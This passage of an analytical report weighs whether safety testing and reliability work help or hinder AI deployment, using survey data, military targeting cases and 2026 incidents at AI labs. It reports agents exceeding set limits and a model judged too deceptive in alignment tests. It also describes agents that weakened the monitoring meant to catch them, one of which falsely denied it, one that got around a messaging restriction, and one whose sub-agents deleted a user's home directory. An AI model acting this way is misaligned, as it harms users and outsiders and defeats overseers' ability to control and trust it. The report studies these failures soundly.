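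A good argument for fewer barriers is that a slow test can lower reliability if it delays a better system. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model that spends a year in testing will come out with a horizon about a tenth as long as the newest model's. Forces that required a year of certification would always be using obsolete AI, and the newer model might well be more reliable too.

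One reason managers undervalue this work may be that it produces little they can see at first. In *Consequences and Tradeoffs*, a 2019 article for the research organisation MITRE, Andrei interviews Chuck Howell, MITRE's chief scientist for dependable AI. Howell says that a quick prototype gives people a "glitzy demo" within a week, while a thorough hazard analysis makes "a terrible demo" because there is nothing to see. He expects the benefit of the analysis to appear a year or so later. This is an engineer's experience and not a measurement, but it would explain why an official under pressure for quick results sees testing mainly as delay.

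The Patriot and Minab cases both lacked a rule that somebody had to act on a warning before the system could go on, and neither document deals with this problem. Exercises had already exposed the Patriot's faulty identification system, and an analyst had already spotted the school at Minab. More tests might only have added to the list of known failures, and fewer tests would not have sped up the repairs.

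### Pauses and incidents at AI companies

At AI companies in 2026, the typical failure was a model or agent exceeding the limits its developers had set. The table lists the main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Failure | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | OpenAI tells the government in September | None known |
| August | Unreleased OpenAI model reaches outside systems during a cybersecurity test | Pause in some training, tighter network access and permissions | Two weeks |
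| September | OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | 11 days |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in alignment tests | OpenAI shelves the planned October release | A later model came out in November |
| October | Anthropic reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Not published |

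The August pause applied to the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The September pause was broader. The general kind of failure was familiar by then, since most of the 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June, according to Fortune.

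The two pauses add up to 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress on those days, and its models otherwise improved at the rate METR reports, their time horizons would be about 15% shorter than without the pauses. The true loss must be smaller, because the first pause covered only some of the training and researchers could do other work during both.

The 25 days also shouldn't all be attributed to precaution, since OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, and better containment would have saved the time. Some of what it built afterwards should make the next failure less disruptive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Being able to halt one job quickly reduces the need to halt all of them for a week and a half.

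Other changes impose a continuing burden. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The company says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases. OpenAI is best placed to know this, and its account is direct evidence for part of the trade-off hypothesis. The evidence concerns only speed, though, and customers may still benefit if the delayed models cause them less trouble.

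Whether delaying a flawed model benefits customers depends partly on how often it would fail. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than OpenAI's standards allowed and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Suppose a customer runs 1,000 tasks a day and the new model would have earned an extra dollar on each. A month's delay costs that customer $30,000. If each uncaught failure costs $200, as in the delegation model, the delay saves the customer money only if it prevents more than 150 extra failures, or one in every 200 tasks. OpenAI hasn't published a figure that would show whether the model would have exceeded that rate, and the calculation excludes harm to anyone else.

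The Medicare breach harmed outsiders. Australia's prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began to plan tighter rules, according to Information Age's report of November 2026. The delay in telling the government may do OpenAI more lasting damage than the breach. Cruise similarly lost its regulator's trust by giving an incomplete account of one crash. Anthropic also reported an incident late. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report this "unacceptable".

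Anthropic described the overall impact of its incidents as minimal, yet it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites, but it may also make the evaluations less informative, because an agent that behaves well on a copy of the web may behave differently on the real one, where customers will use it. So a restriction that prevents incidents during testing could leave more failures for customers to discover. Realistic simulations would reduce this problem, but they take work to build and keep up to date.

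Public information suggests that the precautions caused little delay. OpenAI lost less than a month of some of its work and released a newer model soon after shelving the old one. But the incidents did little direct harm, so the case for stopping rests mostly on what a more capable model might have done next. OpenAI accepts that reasoning, at least in principle. It says it will work for international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop, even if that holds back capabilities.

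### Why a case can't supply a rate

The Patriot inquiries were unusual in being able to count both failures and total engagements, but the failure rate is still very uncertain. With two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the friendly-fire rate runs from about 2% to 52%. The data also come from a single month of war, and those conditions may never recur.

For Maven, both the number of strikes that used AI and the number of mistakes are unknown. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had helped select the target of a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing". If the armed forces don't record which strikes used AI, nobody can compare those strikes with the rest. As for mistakes, the one at Minab became public because the missile hit a school full of children. If the same outdated database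 had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the military would probably have recorded it as a success.

Collections of incidents have the same gap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* appropriately hedges its account of the Minab strike with "purportedly" and "reportedly", but a list of press reports grows with journalists' interest as well as with the number of failures. Agents can also make their own failures harder to detect. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the safety monitoring meant to catch them, and one agent then falsely denied it. A company that looks harder for incidents, or is more willing to publish them, may report more than a careless rival that has more failures.

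Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian harm who briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot shootdowns two decades ago, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The US military can check in the third stage of its standard damage assessment, when analysts review all the intelligence on a strike to establish what happened. Cohen's sources said in July that nobody had ordered this review for Minab. If the military did the review routinely and recorded whether AI had helped choose the target, it would have both of the missing counts.

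## Surveys and interviews with people who build and run AI systems

Most AI systems never have an incident that reaches the news, but the people who run them know about many unpublished failures. Researchers can ask these people how far they let an agent act alone, which safeguards they use and what holds them back. The answers are good evidence of what people do and believe, but weaker evidence of what works.

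### How teams put unreliable agents to work

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer answers.

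| Finding | Share | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs for at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| People check whether the output is correct | 74% | 31 |
| The team compared the agent with a non-agent alternative | 39% | 31 |
| "Core technical performance" ranked first among five challenges | 38% | 29 |

The study bases its finding that reliability is the top challenge in developing agents on the last row, which represents 11 people and has a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 56%. The category also covers scalability, response time and computing resources, so some of the 11 may have been thinking of those. Respondents sorted the categories by importance for development and deployment, which isn't quite the same as reporting what goes wrong most.

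The interviews are better evidence that unreliability limits what teams can do. At least seven teams lacked tests that covered their agent's work and relied on experts to review it. At least five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex. Teams could still use these agents by restricting them.

| Restriction | Example from the interviews | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent diagnoses a fault in a live service and an engineer makes the repair | The repair waits for an engineer |
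| Sandbox | An agent updates code in a copy of the system, and the change goes live only after passing tests | Work that tests can't check, and the cost of running the copy |
| Fixed workflow | An insurance agent looks up coverage, reviews medical need, then identifies risks | Cases that call for a different approach |

Read-only access works by making each failure cheaper. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves $10 of an engineer's time and a wrong one wastes $5. If the agent could also make the repair, a success would be worth $20, but a bad repair would cost $200. An agent that is right 80% of the time would save $7 a task on average in read-only mode and lose $24 a task with permission to make repairs. Read-only mode remains the better choice until the agent is right about 95% of the time. At 99%, the agent would save about $9.85 a task in read-only mode and $17.80 with permission to make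 repairs.

A step limit works differently, by letting people catch errors before they compound. An agent with a 99% success rate per step usually fails a 100-step task, but it completes about nine in ten ten-step stretches. If a person checks each stretch and sends failures back, the whole task needs about 11 checks. At five minutes each, the checks take 55 minutes, which is worthwhile if the task would otherwise take a day. If engineers raised the success rate per step to 99.9%, the team could check only the finished task, which would take about six minutes on average, including repeat checks after failures. A team that kept the ten-step limit would still need about ten checks, so it would gain almost nothing from the higher success rate.

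Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues say that teams deliberately trade capability for control. For many of these teams, a restricted agent should be compared with having no agent at all, so this finding is not clear evidence for the trade-off hypothesis. A restriction that turns a loss of $24 a task into a gain of $7 makes the agent more useful. It makes the agent less useful only once the agent is reliable enough to work without the restriction.

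Waiting for a person is also less of a problem for these teams than it would be for others. Two-thirds of respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. Teams may have chosen jobs where delay is acceptable because an unreliable agent can do them under supervision. If so, the survey provides little evidence about the jobs nobody has been willing to give an agent, where better reliability might be most valuable.

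### Tests that mislead and models that change

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, which write and repair code, and then surveyed 80 more. The interviews took place between February and May 2026, so they describe more recent practice.

Teams increasingly decide how they will evaluate an agent before they build it. Programmers can often trace a bug in ordinary software to a line of code, but an agent's mistake may come from the model, its instructions, a tool or a combination of these. One interviewee said that a team without an evaluation is "completely blind". Such a team can't tell whether a change made the agent better or worse.

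But 18 of the 20 interviewees said they had no trustworthy measure of whether an agent's work was good. Some tests were out of date and rejected solutions better than the expected one. Others checked whether code ran but not whether anybody could maintain it. One interviewee got different scores from two runs of the same system and couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or a design flaw. This is a practical consequence of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured. Repeating each test many times would help, but interviewees said that running the full set after every change was already too expensive.

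An agent can also change when its builders do nothing, because the company that supplies its model may update it and alter how the agent plans and uses its tools. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". Some teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their agents.

Switching to a stronger model can cause trouble, because the rules and fallbacks that builders added to make up for the old model's weaknesses can hold back the new one. One interviewee called these rules and fallbacks "shackles". This is the problem of the old guard in the delegation model. Interviewees expected some parts to last, such as fast checking of results, and others to become obsolete with the next model. In the survey, 68% rated telling the two apart as an effective practice, though it is probably difficult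 to do.

Some teams left safeguards out because they feared these would reduce performance. "Everyone knows it is dangerous", one interviewee said, and explained that the team dealt with problems as they came up. Leaving safeguards out could have serious consequences. In one incident, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. In another, an agent spent nearly an hour finding a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages.

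These incidents suggest that a written instruction is a poor safeguard, because an agent can forget it or work around it. About 81% of survey respondents rated it effective to enforce important limits outside the instructions, for example by denying access to files the agent doesn't need. Such a limit can reduce performance very little if it blocks only actions the job never requires. The builders who feared safeguards may have been thinking of broader ones. Respondents gave only opinions, so the survey doesn't measure how many incidents the narrower limits prevent or how much useful work they block.

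### Faster delivery and less stable software

Google's DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) programme has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. Its latest annual report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), uses nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. It compares AI adoption with throughput (how fast and how often a team's changes reach users) and with instability (how often releases need urgent repair or are made only to fix an earlier incident).

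The 2024 edition of DORA's report linked each 25% increase in AI adoption to an estimated 1.5% decrease in throughput and 7.2% increase in instability. In the 2025 edition, heavier AI use was linked to higher throughput, but still to higher instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget it was unsurprising that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

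Whether such a team is better off depends on how much harm a failed release does. Suppose a team used to make 100 releases a month, of which 10 failed, and with AI it makes 120, of which 14 fail. It gains 16 good releases and four more failures, so it is better off if a failure does less than four times as much harm as a good release does good. A team that runs a payment system might well be worse off. DORA tested whether AI made instability less harmful, as it might if teams could repair failures faster, and found no evidence that it did. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

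If reliability work affects how much AI helps, teams with better engineering practices should benefit more from AI. DORA considered 15 practices and conditions and found that seven amplified AI's benefits, including strong version control, working in small batches and a clear company policy on AI. Automated testing isn't one of the seven, but it may still be useful, since a practice that helps every team equally would not change the difference AI makes.

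The results for individual practices are mixed. Teams that often restored an earlier version after a change (rolling back) saw a bigger gain in team performance from AI, although rolling back did not directly reduce instability. In teams that worked in small batches, AI use was associated with better products and less friction, but slightly smaller gains in individual effectiveness. DORA thinks this trade-off is worthwhile, which seems right if a working product matters more than individual effectiveness.

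The report's foreword, by the writer Gene Kim, describes a pilot at Adidas that bears more directly on testing. Teams that got fast feedback on their changes and could alter their software independently reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams with slow feedback and closely linked systems gained little or nothing. This fits the complement hypothesis, but the productivity measure included the number of code changes, which AI can inflate. The teams also differed in how their software was built, so faster feedback may not explain the whole gap.

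DORA's respondents also chose how much to use AI. The adoption score combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it first and how far they trust its output. Teams whose AI works well presumably trust it more, which could link adoption to good results even if adoption had no effect. This explanation fits the link between adoption and instability less well, because frequent failures should reduce trust. The survey's evidence that adoption increases instability is therefore somewhat more convincing than its evidence of benefits. DORA now describes its results as comparisons between people and no longer as effects.

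Records from automated testing avoid some of these problems. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million runs of CircleCI's build-and-test service in August 2026. Teams were running more checks than earlier in the year, and success rates on their main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low. Yet most teams weren't delivering software any faster, because reviewing and combining changes hadn't sped up as much as starting them. So reliability improved without a visible gain in output. The comparison over time can't show that the extra checks caused the recovery. CircleCI sells testing, so it had little reason to play down the benefits.

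More output can create a need for reliability work. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the extra changes led Spotify to revise its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. If other companies do the same, the teams that use AI most will also report the most reliability work in surveys. Readers who simply compare teams could then mistake that work for a cause of high output or instability, when it was a response to both.

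### Fewer firms willing to skip human approval

One measure of usefulness is how much people entrust to a system. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys in which the technology news site VentureBeat asked firms whether they let agents change live systems after automated checks, without human review. In July 2026, 75% of firms with autonomous agents either allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

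The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from firms with autonomous agents. Only 32% of those firms already allowed unreviewed changes. The headline figure also includes the 24% that planned to, so much of it reflects intentions, which can change within a month without any change to the systems.

Both samples consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each time. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI. That can't explain the fall, because these decision-makers were the more willing group in both months and their own figure fell from 88% to 61%. But the samples seem to have differed in some other way, because the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, and use of an established product seems unlikely to have nearly doubled in a month. Trust may have fallen, but the size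 of the fall is doubtful.

The survey also offers a possible reason for caution. Among firms that test agents and other AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the previous year. This fits what Lyu's interviewees said about misleading tests. The figure is a share of firms rather than a failure rate, so a firm with one failure among 200 released features counts the same as a firm with one failure among two. The survey also doesn't show whether the firms with failures were the ones that kept human approval.

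If failures did make firms more cautious, unreliability is keeping agents from some of the work they could do. That would support the complement hypothesis, since firms could allow that work again if reliability improved. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review, 26% monitoring of live systems and 21% automated evaluation. Human review adds a cost to every case it covers, while monitoring and automated evaluation help engineers find failures to repair, so a total reliability budget would combine two different kinds of spending.

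### What the answers leave out

The main results from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues cover only agents that reached a pilot or production. If most abandoned agents also ran for ten steps or fewer, that limit would not explain why the others survived. The study's full dataset includes prototypes and research systems, which tend to run for longer without a person, but a prototype that customers have never used isn't a failed product. To find out whether restrictions help agents survive, researchers would have to follow a group of projects from the start and count how many close.

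METR's first developer trial showed that people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, 16 of 20 interviewees said AI had made their coding faster and none said it had made it slower. The interviewees may be right, since the tools have improved, but they also build the tools they were describing. Survey answers can also change sharply within a year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers claiming to save at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The drop probably reflects a change in who answered or in what they counted as time saved, since AI coding tools did not get that much worse.

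Company records don't always show how useful an AI system is. One of Lyu's interviewees worked at an organisation whose AI-written code had grown 45-fold, from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. The organisation had no way to determine what the increase was worth.

Pan's survey reached people through Berkeley events and courses, a practitioners' meetup and the researchers' networks. Lyu's interviewees came mostly from large technology companies, and 55 of the 80 survey respondents came from Prolific, a study-recruitment website. Lyu's team screened out respondents who couldn't describe an agent they had built, and found no significant difference between the ratings of the two recruited groups. Still, none of these samples can show what share of all agents works in a given way. They are more useful for learning which problems exist and what people have tried.

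### Why a bottleneck doesn't show that spending pays

Builders who rank reliability first are saying that it is important or that they have too little of it. Whether spending more on reliability would pay off also depends on how much the money improves it and how the operator uses the improvement.

Two teams can both truthfully tell a researcher that reliability is their biggest problem, yet gain very different amounts from improving it. Suppose each runs 1,000 tasks a month with the payoffs from the delegation model, where a success earns $10, an uncaught failure loses $200 and a review costs $3. Each spends $50,000 to raise its agent's success rate from 98.5% to 99.5%. The first team uses the output unchecked, so it gains $2,100 a month and recovers the money in about two years. The second has a person review every task, both before and after the improvement, so it gains $100 a month and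 would need more than 40 years.

The second team may be more typical, since most of Pan's respondents had people checking outputs. For such teams, much of the benefit of reliability work would come from needing fewer checks, but the survey doesn't show whether teams reduce their checks as their agents improve. Reliability could also be a team's biggest problem and still be a bad investment, because some failures may be too expensive to fix now or may disappear with the next model anyway.

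Teams that benefited from an agent may not know whether reliability work was the reason. Of the respondents who had compared their agent with an alternative, 83% (probably ten of 12) preferred the agent. In the same questionnaire, Pan asked teams with agents in production to rate the return on the whole system, including every cost of building and running it. To measure the return on reliability work, a survey would have to separate out what teams spent on testing, repairs and review, and record how failures, hours of checking and finished tasks changed afterwards.
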